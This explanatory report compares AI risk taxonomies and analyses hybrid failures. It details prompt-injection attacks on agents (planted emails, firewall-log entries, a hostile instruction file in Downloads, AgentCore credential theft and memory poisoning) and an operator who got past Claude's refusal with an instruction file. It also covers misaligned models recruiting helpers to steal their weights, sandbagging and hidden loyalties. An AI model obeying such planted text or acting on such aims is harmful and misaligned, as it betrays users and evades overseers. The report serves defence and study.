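# AI failures that combine misuse, accident and structural causes

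## What are the misuse, accident and structural categories, and what makes a failure hybrid?

Researchers usually sort the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) by where the harm comes from. In misuse, a person uses an AI system to do harm on purpose. In an accident, the system behaves in a way that neither its user nor its developer intended. In structural risk, the harm comes from the incentives and interactions of many companies, states or people, so changing any one party's conduct would not have prevented it.

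A hybrid failure is a harm whose causes fall under more than one of these categories. For example, an attacker can plant text on a web page that makes somebody else's AI assistant act against its user when it reads the page. A model whose training has gone wrong could pass dangerous knowledge to people who want to do harm. A routine setup error can spread through an industry whose firms compete hard and buy from the same supplier.

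### The 2019 argument about structure

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) added the structural category at a time when most analysts divided AI risks into misuse and accidents. The article defines misuse risks as those in which people use AI unethically. The clearest cases involve malice, such as faking video for political disruption or turning a drone into a mobile bomb. Accident risks are harms from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes. Each category had its own experts and remedies. Those worried about misuse discussed whether researchers should review sensitive work before publishing it, while those worried about accidents tried to make systems more robust and easier to interpret.

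Zwetsloot and Dafoe object that people who think in terms of misuse and accidents tend to look only at the last step of a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. Anyone who does so will propose ethical guidelines, limits on obviously dangerous technology and punishment of the culprits. The chain is often much longer and offers more places to intervene.

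Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. Interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, and on one prominent reading this helped cause the war and widen it. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. Whatever the railways contributed fits neither of the older categories, misuse and accident, because nobody had to misuse the trains and the trains ran as designed.

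The article also offers a test, which is whether different behaviour by a single actor would have made the harm much less likely. People who think in terms of misuse or accidents assume that it would. The former want to change a malicious individual's motives, incentives or access, while the latter want a more patient, competent or cautious engineer. People who take the structural perspective assume that in many situations the level of risk would stay about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe suggest that with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

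Structure and AI can affect each other in either direction. AI might help a state find and destroy an enemy's hidden nuclear missiles, which would put even defensively minded governments under pressure to strike first in a crisis. Competition can also push people to build or run AI systems dangerously, as when engineers at Uber switched off a self-driving car's emergency brake. Zwetsloot and Dafoe include risks that at first look like plain accidents or misuse. They wanted analysts to "complement" those two perspectives with a structural one, which can apply to a harm already classed as an accident or misuse.

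### How the perspective became a category

*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post by Whittlestone and a co-author, responds to people using "structural risk" for several different ideas. It argues that if structure is a way of looking at risk, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, because one can look at any risk that way. One can still ask how much structural causes matter to a particular risk. In one example, researchers who need publications and reputation may spread language models that other people then use for mass misinformation, which involves both bad incentives and bad intent. In another, AI can make surveillance more rewarding and so erode privacy without any malice or incompetence. The post accepts that it is sometimes useful to speak of risks that arise mostly from structure, as long as everyone recognizes that this category has vague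 edges.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as AI at least as good as the top one per cent of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks. This later scheme groups risks into four areas by the kind of safeguard that would help.

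In misuse, the adversary is a user who deliberately has the system cause harm against the developer's intent. In misalignment, the adversary is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. Mistakes have no adversary, and the system causes harm through a short sequence of outputs without knowing that it will. For example, a program running a power grid might overload and burn out a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. The complexity of the world drives these mistakes. Structural risks also have no adversary, but are driven by incentives and culture. These harms arise from interactions among several people, organisations or AI systems, and changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented them.

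Misalignment and mistakes together cover most of what the 2019 article called accidents, and the line between them depends on what information a system has. Shah and colleagues draw that line by examining the reasons for a harmful output. An intrinsic reason is a factor that the system could in principle predict, and that must therefore be present in the system or its training. The system need not be able to put the factor into words. It counts if researchers could train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to detect it. Harm that occurs for intrinsic reasons the designers would not endorse is misalignment. These reasons may lie in faulty training inputs, such as human raters who reward a model for agreeing with them, or in flawed cognition, such as an internal goal that nobody wanted.

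An extrinsic reason for a failure lies in the system's surroundings. Suppose a system jokes about death to a user who is at a funeral. This is a mistake because the joke might have been funny elsewhere and the system lacked the fact that made it hurtful. On this view, an examiner can assess misalignment for given inputs by studying the model alone, but assessing misuse, mistakes and structural risks requires examining how and where people deploy it.

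The line between mistakes and misalignment is harder to draw in practice than in the funeral example. An AI system took advice from sarcastic material and suggested adding glue to pizza so that the cheese would stick. Shah and colleagues also class this as a mistake. But the system had processed the sarcastic text, and if a probe could have found a trace of the sarcasm in the system's internal activity, the output would arguably count as misalignment under the test of intrinsic reasons.

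The adversary a developer has in mind also affects what it tests. A dangerous capability evaluation measures whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm. It usually relies on proxy tasks, because evaluators can't ask a test subject to build a real weapon. In red teaming, people or programs play the attacker and try to get past a system's safeguards. DeepMind's plan for misuse uses capability evaluations to determine whether safeguards are necessary and red teaming to determine whether they are sufficient. A propensity evaluation tests what a model tends to do unprompted. For example, a capability evaluation might show that a model can write working malware, while a propensity evaluation might show that it never does so unless someone asks.

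Dafoe is an author of both the 2019 article and the DeepMind paper, but the structural category changed between them. It began as a way to look for the causes behind a misuse or an accident, and became a separate area for harms that are neither. The DeepMind paper keeps the counterfactual test almost unchanged, but its fuller discussion adds two conditions: neither a human nor an AI intends the harm, and the cause extends over a long enough time that people could in principle counteract it. The lack of intent separates structural risks from misuse and misalignment, and the slow build-up separates them from mistakes. Whittlestone's misinformation example, in which pressure to publish put the tools in the hands of malicious users, would fail the first condition.

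Shah and colleagues say their four areas are not a categorisation, because they are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. They expect many real scenarios to involve more than one area. In their example, a misaligned system gets a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They suggest combining the safeguards from each area in such cases.

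The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which drew on more than 100 experts, instead uses three categories: misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include both unreliable answers and scenarios in which AI systems escape human control, which DeepMind puts in separate categories. Systemic risks resemble structural risks more in name than in meaning. They result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society and the economy, and the chapters on them cover jobs and people's autonomy. This definition is based on scale of use and does not include incentives that drive careful people into risky choices, which are central to the 2019 article.

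Bengio and colleagues also state that their categories are neither exhaustive nor mutually exclusive. For example, they place manipulation under malicious use, but their section on it also covers companion apps that developers optimised for engagement and that can foster unintended psychological dependence. They discuss the same apps again under systemic risks to autonomy.

Companies also define these terms differently. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* divides failures into human misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption. Its misuse category covers uses that violate laws and democratic values, including censorship and surveillance by political actors. A government that buys a censorship tool from a willing developer is therefore misusing AI under OpenAI's definition, but not under DeepMind's, because the use does not go against the developer's intent.

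| Scheme | Deliberate harm by people | Unintended behaviour of the system | Harm at the level of society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse | Accident | Structure, as a perspective on any risk |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse | Misalignment; mistakes | Structural risks |
| Bengio and colleagues | Misuse | Malfunctions | Systemic risks |
| OpenAI | Human misuse | Misaligned AI | Societal disruption |

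### Where does negligence go?

Krueger (2023) raises a different objection, to the two original categories of accident and misuse, in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. He is writing about existential risk, or "x-risk", the risk of human extinction or something comparable. He expects reckless and negligent deployment of AI by people who do not pay for the harm they impose on others, and regards this as the default for any unregulated technology with large side effects. He argues that calling the result an accident suggests nobody could have predicted it and excuses the developers, who should have known better and in some cases almost certainly did. Calling it misuse suggests that someone intended the harm. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept a little of that risk for a large personal gain. Krueger thinks that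 most existential risk from AI is structural in this way, like climate change.

Rohin Shah, later first author of the DeepMind paper, disagreed in a reply to the post, saying that "accident" assigns more blame than "structural" does. When a company's product fails and people call it an accident, they ask why the company did not deal with the problem. For example, people call the Boeing 737-MAX crashes accidents and blame Boeing for them. To Shah, "structural" sounds as though no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger called this a good point and agreed there was a rhetorical case against talking about structure. But he still thought "structural" was often the better description, because "accident" leads people to believe that developers only need to take more care, when incentives will push them to take less. He later added that his main objection was to treating the two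 terms as a dichotomy.

This is partly a dispute about connotation, as several commenters in the thread said. But Steven Byrnes, who defends the word "accident", agreed that accident and misuse also leave out some cases: two countries might each set an AGI to win a war, and humanity might die in the crossfire even though each system was doing what its designers wanted. A commenter under Whittlestone's post points to a finer scale in law, which runs from intent through oblique intent (a known side effect), recklessness (a known chance of one) and negligence (a chance the person should have known about) to accident, which the person could not have been expected to foresee. Krueger's cases mostly fall in the middle of that scale, where neither "accident" nor "misuse" fits well.

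DeepMind's four areas do not obviously cover a developer who releases a system despite clear warnings. DeepMind describes structural risks as harms for which "no single agent is at fault", which is close to what Shah meant by "structural" in 2023. This developer is at fault, so the case seems to fall outside the structural area, and it is not misuse because no user meant any harm. That leaves misalignment or a mistake, and the choice between them depends on what was going on inside the system, not on the developer's negligence.

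### Three ways for a failure to be hybrid

None of these authors distinguishes the ways a failure can fall into more than one category, so the division below is original analysis.

A failure can be hard to classify even when the facts are clear. Suppose a house-sitter finds a note asking her to leave the back door unlocked for the plumber, and she does so without knowing that a burglar wrote it. People who agree on these facts can still disagree about whether the burglar misused the house-sitter or she made a mistake, because "misuse" usually assumes that the person giving instructions is entitled to give them. Negligent deployment is ambiguous in the same way. Further investigation would not settle it, because the disagreement is about how broadly to define "misuse" or "accident".

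A failure with missing evidence can look like a hybrid one, particularly when it involves an AI agent. An agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools such as a browser, a terminal or email, over many steps and with limited human oversight. Richard Ngo, in the talk *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, argues that misuse of an agent will amount to telling it to go off and do something on its own, and that after this first step it will look in many ways identical to a misaligned agent. Ngo suggests that the first step may be the wrong place to divide threats. The classification still depends on that step, however, so if an investigator can't establish what it was, the failure is unexplained and may or may not be hybrid.

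A failure can also be hybrid because it needed two causes from different categories. For example, the lock on a shop's back door might fail on the same night that a thief tries the handle. The shop would have kept its stock if the lock had worked or the thief hadn't come. DeepMind's example of the misaligned system and its malicious helper fits this pattern if neither could have got the weights out alone.

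The requirement that each cause be necessary excludes some cases that look mixed. In the thread under Krueger's post, Rob Bensinger considers someone who tries to become dictator with the help of an AGI but cannot control it. He would count the outcome as an accident, because what a person wanted to do with an AI does not matter if they are completely unable to achieve it. The malice was not a necessary cause, since a well-meaning builder with the same lack of control would have produced much the same outcome.

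In the remaining kind, a structural cause lies behind an accident or a misuse. Suppose a courier firm pays its drivers by the parcel, and one of them speeds and hits a cyclist. The collision is an accident, and a slower driver would have avoided it. But if the firm dismisses him, his replacement will face the same rates and time pressure, and sooner or later there will be another collision. This is the 2019 counterfactual applied to a run of similar events, since changing one driver's behaviour prevents one crash but barely changes the overall risk. Repairing the shop's faulty lock, by contrast, also protects the shop against the next thief.

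A single event can be hybrid in more than one of these ways. If the lock failed because its maker had cut costs to compete with cheaper rivals, the burglary needed both a defect and a thief, and the defect had a structural cause. The shopkeeper can replace the lock, but the maker's other locks will have the same fault.

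## When planted text turns an innocent user's agent hostile, which category does the harm belong to?

In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material that an AI system will read, and the system follows them as if they came from its user. The user may have asked only for a summary. The attacker never accesses the user's account, and the agent that does the damage has no harmful aim of its own. People who agree on these facts still classify the harm differently, and developers will test and repair different things depending on the category they choose.

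### How the attack works

Suppose an office worker asks an agent to summarise the week's email. She has connected it to her mailbox and file storage, so it can read messages, look up documents and send replies. One message comes from a stranger, who wrote part of it for the agent rather than for her.

An agent of this kind runs in a loop. The Hacker News' *AWS, Google, and Vercel Agent Flaws Let Attackers Trigger Tools* (2026) describes the normal sequence. Software around the model sends it the user's request, the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far and a list of available tools. If the model decides it needs a tool, it returns a structured request that names the tool and the inputs. The software runs the tool, adds the result to the conversation and starts the loop again.

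In the example, the first tool call fetches the email, and the text of every message, including the stranger's, enters the same stream as the worker's request. Developers can label which parts came from the user and which from a tool, and train the model to give those labels weight. But nothing forces the model to treat text labelled as tool output only as data, because it chooses its next step based on everything in the stream. If the stranger's passage looks enough like a legitimate part of the job, the next tool call may search the worker's files and the one after that may send them to an outside address. The software carries out both calls because the worker's account has permission to read those files and send mail. The model then gives her the summary she asked for.

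The security firm Zenity Labs has demonstrated something close to this. According to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Vulnerable to ‘Silent Hijacking,’ Security Researchers Warn*, an injection sent by email gave Zenity access to Google Drive accounts linked to ChatGPT and let it plant false "memories", stored notes that could compromise the user's later sessions. In the same research, agents built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio leaked whole customer databases.

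Attackers can plant text almost anywhere an agent reads. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* describes an attack that Tenet Security presented in August 2026, which travels through a company's own security logs. Cloudflare's firewall works as its makers intended when it blocks a malicious web request and copies it word for word into a log, but this puts the attacker's text where an agent can read it. An analyst later asks an agent to review the blocked requests, and the agent mistakes the attacker's text for a genuine finding. It then changes the company's domain settings to send traffic to the attacker, and reports the problem as resolved.

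### Trying the categories on the email example

Shah and colleagues' definition of misuse requires a user who deliberately has the system cause harm. The office worker is the user, and she wanted a summary, so her case doesn't fit. Zwetsloot and Dafoe's looser 2019 definition covers people who use AI unethically. It could include the stranger who emailed her, if sending her an email counts as using her agent.

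Two findings by the security company Check Point show that nearly the same mechanism can produce different categories of harm, depending on whose agent it is. Coding agents such as Claude Code read an instruction file in the project folder at the start of each session and treat it as trusted guidance. ETN's *Tekoälyagentti voidaan kaapata projektitiedostolla* reports that a single operator exploited this while breaking into the systems of nine Mexican government agencies. Claude at first refused to take part. The operator then put instructions for penetration testing (authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses) into the file, and every later session picked them up. Over 34 sessions, 1,088 commands from the operator led the AI to execute 5,317 commands. This is plain misuse, because the operator was the user. But Check Point found that an attacker can also slip a file into someone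 else's project and use the agent's trust in it against an innocent developer.

Misalignment fits the email example poorly. The model would have written an ordinary summary without the stranger's message, and it gains nothing from the files. In Shah and colleagues' sense, a misaligned system knowingly causes harm for reasons intrinsic to the system. A readiness to obey strangers is arguably a flaw of that intrinsic kind, but the model in the example need not know that it is causing harm.

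Shah and colleagues reserve the term "mistake" for harms without an adversary, which rules out this case because someone arranged for the agent to go wrong. The harm still resembles a mistake in that the agent did not know who had written the passage or why. The difference between a mistake and an attack can be small. Many websites now publish text files that guide AI agents around their contents, and TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* describes a survey of 8,265 such files on 6,214 domains. On 120 domains, the researchers found references to software packages or web addresses that nobody had registered. These were probably a mix of copying errors, names of abandoned projects and names invented by a language model. When the researchers registered some of the names and put up packages that reported back on installation, a Fortune 500 company's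 systems made contact in under an hour, and a few dozen more followed. An agent that follows the documentation makes a harmless mistake while such a name is unregistered, but the same action completes an attack once a criminal has registered it.

Structural risk can be set aside for the single event. Either the stranger or the developer could have prevented this harm by acting differently.

The email example required both a person who meant harm and a system that mistook a stranger's text for its user's wishes. These causes are of different kinds, and the files would have stayed where they were if either had been missing, so this is a hybrid failure in the strict sense, like the shop with the faulty lock. Whether the stranger "misused" the agent is still a matter of wording, as it was with the house-sitter.

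### What each reading tells a developer to do

If a developer sees the attack as misuse by a third party, the focus is on the stranger who planted the text. Red teams should then include people who control some of what the agent reads but have no access to the account. The defence is to make such attacks harder to mount and quicker to spot. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, runs decoy servers for this purpose. Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* reports that in August 2026 an unknown attacker tried to write false tool descriptions with hidden instructions into one of these servers. An agent that connected would have read instructions to send out login details, write ransomware or ignore its safety rules. No agent loaded them, and AWS thinks the attacker was probably only testing the technique.

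The usual safeguards against misuse do little here, though. A developer can refuse a malicious user's request or close the account, but the stranger who planted the text has no account, and the user's request to summarise email gave the developer no reason to refuse.

Others treat the case as an accident caused by poor robustness, because the model should have recognised that a sentence inside an email does not carry the user's authority. A developer who takes this view measures how often planted text changes the agent's behaviour. Training and filters can then lower that rate. This approach is sensible but limited, because some attacks bypass the model entirely. At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi presented flaws in agent software from AWS, Google and Vercel. The software accepted data formatted as a tool request without checking that a model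 had produced it. According to The Hacker News, the model never ran in several of the attacks, so training could not have prevented them. The three companies had fixed these flaws by the day of the talk, but a similar shortcut was still present in AWS's open-source code in early August.

*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes a similar weakness in Anthropic's browser extension, Claude for Chrome. The extension waited for a user's click before starting one of nine built-in tasks but never checked that the click was real. Another extension could fake a click and have Claude read the user's Gmail. Manifold Security, which found the flaw, rated its severity as high, and as critical for anyone who had turned on the mode that lets Claude act without asking.

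Since the 1980s, security engineers have called this general pattern a confused deputy, meaning a trusted program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The standard example is a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a computer can run) on a shared machine. The compiler has permission to write to a billing file. A user who lacks that permission names the billing file as the destination for the compiler's output, and the compiler overwrites the accounts. This happens without a break-in because the compiler holds both its own authority and the user's, and has no way to tell which one to use for a given request.

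The agent in the email example is in much the same position, since it holds the worker's authority and acts on the stranger's words. A developer who reads the case this way assumes that the model will eventually obey the wrong text, and tests which files the agent could then reach, where it could send them, and whether anyone would have to approve. The developer then fixes the agent's permissions. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) summarises guidance from Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training body, who recommend limiting each search to what the user may see before any results reach the model. An agent should not be able to open a record that its user cannot open through the normal application. Matt Garman, the head of AWS, has similarly written that an agent should have no more permissions than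 the employee it works for, according to Observer's *Amazon Security Chief Stephen Schmidt on What Customers Really Want* (2026).

Inherited permissions would not have protected the office worker, however. She is allowed to read her own files and send mail, so the agent stayed within her authority even though it did more than she had asked. An access-control system cannot detect that unless somebody has written down what the task requires. AWS makes a related point about developers, whose broad permissions assume that a human will use judgement, but an agent inherits the permissions without the judgement. Garman also expects many jobs to call for narrower access than the employee has, which is the part of his advice that matters in this example.

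The compiler's designers also had an easier problem because the file name arrived in its own field. They could have attached the user's authority to the name and had the compiler check that authority before writing to the file. But an agent receives the worker's request and the stranger's passage in one stream of text, and no field marks whose authority each sentence carries.

All three readings are valid, and a developer could act on each of them. The confused deputy reading best explains the size of the harm. Two agents may follow the instructions planted in an email equally often, but if one of them cannot send data out, it will leak nothing.

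### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

In October 2026 Forever Security, a company that monitors its customers' AI agents, reported an attack on a customer's computer, which Help Net Security's *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* (2026) describes in detail. Forever's software had stopped a coding agent from installing a known malicious package from npm, a public library of JavaScript code. The package belonged to a campaign that had gone unnoticed for about two years. The researchers, Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, wanted to know where the instruction to install it had come from.

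The planted instructions came from a plain text file in the user's Downloads folder. Developers put files of this type in a project folder to tell coding agents how the project works. This one looked like dull engineering guidelines and targeted Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Nobody knew how it got there. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the researchers' best guess is that a browser picked it up from a compromised website. A website can save a file to that folder without a click or permission from the user. Operating systems ask for approval before they run a downloaded program, but that check doesn't apply to text files.

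Codex follows these files only in trusted folders, and Downloads becomes trusted once the user has worked there. When the researchers opened Codex in that folder and gave it a task, it first changed its own settings and installed the package. Those settings apply to the whole computer, so every later session also ran the attacker's command, whatever project the user had open.

Weizman and Samet then wrote a file for Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent, which they found much harder to fool. The version that worked included instructions for a small settings change, presented as a company's internal gateway. The change sent Claude Code's traffic, including the user's login token, through a server that the researchers controlled. With a captured token, they could take over the account without running any code on the victim's machine.

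Half of Forever's customers run an agent in the Downloads folder at least sometimes, according to Clubic's *Codex et Claude Code peuvent être piégés par un fichier*, and Claude Code had started from that folder on their machines more than 1,300 times. A quarter of the agent sessions that Forever measured also opened a real web browser, so an agent might itself download the file that later turns it hostile.

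Forever argues that the agents worked as designed and that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch. It compares them to a browser, which is not defective just because it displays a fraudulent page. If that is right, the harm is hard to call an "accident", which normally means that a system behaved in a way its developers did not intend. Codex's developers intended it to obey instruction files, but not this one.

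"Nothing to patch" seems too generous to the developers, though. Operating systems already track which programs came from the internet and ask before running them, and an agent could treat instruction files the same way. Check Point discovered that a setting hidden in a project file could start an attacker's command as soon as Claude Code opened the project, and ETN reports that this and related flaws have since been fixed. So a developer does sometimes treat misplaced trust in a project file as a defect. The developer chooses where to draw that line, and users who follow Forever's advice to keep agents out of the Downloads folder are compensating for that choice.

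### How often injections succeed

Researchers reported high success rates for several of these attacks in 2026. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* describes tests on README files, the setup guides that come with software projects. The researchers hid an extra step, such as an instruction to synchronise files, among the normal ones and checked whether an agent sent sensitive data to an outside server.

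| Attack | Agent | Reported success rate | What counted as success | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file in Downloads | Codex | Over 90% | The agent ran the attacker's code | Help Net Security |
| Instruction file in Downloads | Claude Code | About 50% | The agent redirected its own traffic | Help Net Security |
| The same file, with a helper agent | Claude Code | About 20% | Code ran within the same session | Help Net Security |
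| Planted entry in a firewall log | Claude Code | 9 out of 10 | The hijack succeeded | Infosecurity Magazine |
| Hidden step in a README file | AI coding agents | Up to 85% | Sensitive data left the machine | Help Net Security |

The rows are not comparable. "Up to 85%" is the worst result across a range of conditions, so the average must be lower. If nine out of ten means ten trials, the true rate could be anywhere from about 55 to nearly 100 per cent. The meaning of the 50 per cent for Claude Code is also unclear, because Help Net Security ties it to the change of settings, whereas Mynavi News' *CodexとClaude Codeに攻撃の恐れ、悪意ある指示ファイルで不正コード実行* (2026) gives it as the share of cases in which Claude Code processed remote code, a later and more serious stage. Most of the Codex tests used a harmless stand-in that opened a calculator, and the researchers ran the real package only once, on an isolated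 virtual machine.

The safeguards matter as much as the model. Claude Code normally asks a person to approve a change like the one in Forever's test, and often refuses changes that look wrong. Tenet ran its log attack on the setup Cloudflare recommends, which makes the result more worrying than one from a deliberately weakened system.

All of these figures also describe finished attacks. The Codex file was 13 kilobytes long, and its length and tedium helped it work, since Codex refuses a short request to install the package. Someone presumably learned that by trying, so a 90 per cent success rate for the final version doesn't mean that nine in ten attackers would succeed at their first attempt. A developer who tests an agent against a fixed collection of known attacks may make the opposite error, and report a low success rate when an attacker who keeps revising would achieve a higher one.

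Repeated attempts raise the attacker's chance of success even if the attacker learns nothing from them. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An agent that falls for one injection in a hundred is nearly safe for someone who meets a single planted message, but the chance of at least one success is almost 10 per cent after 10 attempts and about 63 per cent after 100. At the 50 per cent success rate that Forever reports for Claude Code, five attempts would give the attacker a 97 per cent chance.

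Attempts are rarely independent, so the true figure can be higher or lower than the formula's. The same text may fail against the same agent every time for the same reason, in which case repeating it gains the attacker little. An attacker who sees why an attempt failed and rewrites the text will do better than the formula predicts. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* mentions a hacking competition in which one prompt got a chatbot to transfer $47,000. That prompt may have followed a great many failed ones, so it is weak evidence of how likely a single attempt is to succeed.

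An individual deciding whether to let an agent read her mail should look mainly at the single-attempt rate. For a company with thousands of agent sessions a day, or a developer with millions of users, the repeated-attempt rate better reflects the exposure. An attacker who plants text on a web page spends nothing extra for each agent that visits, and may need only one to comply.

### A single compromised agent and a permissive default

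Zenity Labs published a different kind of case on 8 October 2026, involving Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service on which companies run their AI agents. *AgentCorruption* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains how an attacker who could chat with one publicly available agent was able to reach every AgentCore agent in the same customer account and region.

The attack began with a message to the public agent. Each agent runs in its own small virtual machine, where a service issues temporary login credentials for whatever the agent is allowed to do. Zenity's researchers built a simple agent with an ordinary tool for fetching web pages. They asked it in the chat to collect those credentials and send them to an outside server, and it did. The credentials also worked from the researchers' own computer.

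What an attacker could do with the stolen credentials depended on the agent's role, which is its list of permissions. AgentCore's default role covered all AgentCore resources in the region, not only that agent's. The researchers could use it to list the other agents, download their source code, and call internal agents that their owners had never meant to make public. They could also read private conversations and collect stored passwords for connected services. They wrote entries into other agents' long-term memory that made those agents consult an outside web page before each answer and follow whatever it contained. These entries remain after the stolen credentials expire, which happens within hours.

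The chain involves more than one category. In the first step, which uses no planted text, the attacker is the user, so this is misuse even under Shah and colleagues' narrow definition. By the end, employees elsewhere in the company are in the same position as the office worker with her email, because they are talking to a familiar agent that follows a stranger's instructions.

The default role was a separate cause from the attacker and the model. Cornelißen points out that with a narrow role, the damage would have stopped at the first agent. The attacker could have broken in without the role's broad permissions, but almost everything that made the break-in serious depended on them. Giving an agent more permissions than it needs is an ordinary deployment error, whether or not a language model is involved. Cornelißen notes that only the first step is new, since cloud engineers have known the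 rest of the pattern for years.

Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also found that the role AgentCore's starter toolkit creates automatically is a significant security risk, because it lets one agent read another's memory. Zenity reported the credentials problem to AWS on 25 December 2025 and the broad role on 12 January 2026. In February, AWS moved AgentCore to a newer version of the credentials service that makes the first step harder. Zenity found the role still unchanged on 22 June and much narrower on 29 September, and does not know exactly when AWS changed it between those dates.

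AWS does not regard any of this as a vulnerability, and a spokesperson called it "expected and documented" behaviour. *AgentCore or AgentSore*, by the security vendor Mitigant, reports that AWS's documentation now describes the automatically created roles as meant for development and testing. On AWS's view, the customer who ran a public agent with such a role made the error. But the role is the default, and many customers will not change it. AWS and the customer both contributed, and either could have prevented the spread.

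Like the negligence that Krueger complained about, this shared error has no obvious place in DeepMind's scheme. In this case, though, the harm also required an attacker.

### Can developers eliminate the problem?

National cyber agencies and AI developers have said that prompt injection can be reduced but not eliminated, because language models receive instructions and data in a single stream of text. Databases once had a related weakness, in which attackers typed commands into a form that expected a name or an address. Programmers reliably fixed this by sending the commands and the data to the database separately. Nobody has an equivalent fix for language models, because a model has to interpret an email to summarise it, and attackers exploit that interpretation. Training can make models obey planted text less often, but it can't guarantee that they will resist the next message, which the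 attacker can write with the training in mind.

This is persuasive as a claim about models, although success rates from a handful of products cannot prove that a cure is impossible. It is less persuasive as a claim about harm. Michael Bargury of Zenity distinguishes soft boundaries, which try to influence the model's behavior, from hard boundaries, which make certain actions technically impossible. The Decoder reports that he calls the soft kind "an imaginary boundary". Blocking an agent from loading images from external addresses is a hard boundary because it closes one route for data to leave, regardless of what the model has read.

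Rittenhouse and Johnson apply the same idea to whole agents. They think the risk is greatest when one agent can access sensitive data, read untrusted content and communicate with the outside world, and they advise companies not to let any single component do all three. In the email example, the component that reads the inbox could not access the file store or send mail. Whatever the stranger wrote, he could not obtain the files. He could still corrupt the summary, perhaps leading the worker to pay a false invoice, but she would have a chance to notice.

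The drawback is that many people want an agent precisely because it has all three. An assistant that answers a client's question by looking up a contract must read the client's message, open the contract and send a reply. For such cases the guidance recommends having separate software check every tool call and refuse any that the rules do not expressly allow, and having a person approve any high-impact action. In December 2026 AWS announced Greenlight, a product along these lines. The Standard's *Amazon bets on trust to get businesses using AI agents* reports AWS's claim that Greenlight checks each action with the rigour of a mathematical proof.

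Such a proof is only as good as the rules. If they allow the agent to send contracts to clients, the software has to be able to identify clients, and a rule that permits mail to any address would let the stranger's request through with a valid proof. Human approval can also fail, and a hurried developer might well have approved the change in Forever's file because it was presented as a company gateway. Ingber and Ivgi found flaws in the software that runs the tool calls, so a defence that moves trust out of the model depends on that software having no such flaws.

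AWS also sells the controls that its staff recommend. Madelein van der Hout, an analyst at Forrester, told Observer that when one provider supplies the infrastructure, the agent software and the security controls, customers still need independent ways to test whether the controls work. She added that large companies run agents across many suppliers' systems, and she doesn't think the industry has fully solved how to govern them together. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advises organisations to name the people responsible for their agents and to keep records of what the agents do. These steps will not stop an injection, but they would help an investigator who, like Forever's researchers, finds a hostile file and cannot tell where it came from.

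Hard boundaries limit what a product can do, and Zenity says that vendors frequently relax them under competitive pressure. If so, the email example has a structural cause behind the other two, because a developer who keeps the boundary risks losing customers to one who drops it. But vendors also face pressure to keep boundaries. Jack Gold, an industry analyst, told AFP in December that many AWS customers were holding back from large-scale use of agents because of security and cost, and Garman agreed that security made most companies hesitate.

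## How could a misaligned model put dangerous capability in the hands of bad actors?

The agent in the email example had no harmful aim until it read the stranger's message, whereas something in a misaligned model's training already inclines it to act against its developer's wishes. The model may still need a person to turn that inclination into serious damage, and the model and the person can combine in at least four ways.

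| Pathway | What the model contributes | What the human contributes | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | The aim of escaping, and inside access | Outside resources and criminal intent | Argued only |
| Harmful help | Willingness to assist, or to suggest harm unprompted | The criminal purpose and the acts that follow | Fine-tuning experiments and developers' tests |
| Underperformance | A low test score that hides a dangerous ability | The later misuse | Underperformance seen in experiments; the route from there to misuse only argued |
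| Hidden loyalty | Secret service to one person | The training that plants the loyalty, and the orders | Models trained to sabotage in experiments; a loyalty in a released model only argued |

### Recruiting a helper

Shah and colleagues describe a model that recruits a malicious helper to smuggle out its weights, but only as an illustration. They report no experiment in which a model tried this.

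A misaligned model that recruited someone to help steal its weights would contribute the aim and whatever inside access it has, perhaps as an agent doing routine engineering work. The person would supply things that a model in a data centre lacks, such as a server to receive the files and the money to run them. Recruitment is a hybrid failure only if the developer's security would stop either party alone but fails against the two together. The case is plain misalignment if the model can send its weights out unaided, and plain theft if the person can take them unaided. If the model tricks an innocent engineer into helping, there is no misuse.

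The helper might gain more than the model intended. *Misalignment or misuse?* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2025) points out that anyone who steals a model's weights is effectively in the position of its designers and can retrain it to suit themselves. That makes recruitment more dangerous but also somewhat less plausible. The paper argues that a system with almost any goal has reason to protect that goal from change. A model capable of planning the theft might well foresee that a malicious helper who held the weights could change its goal at will.

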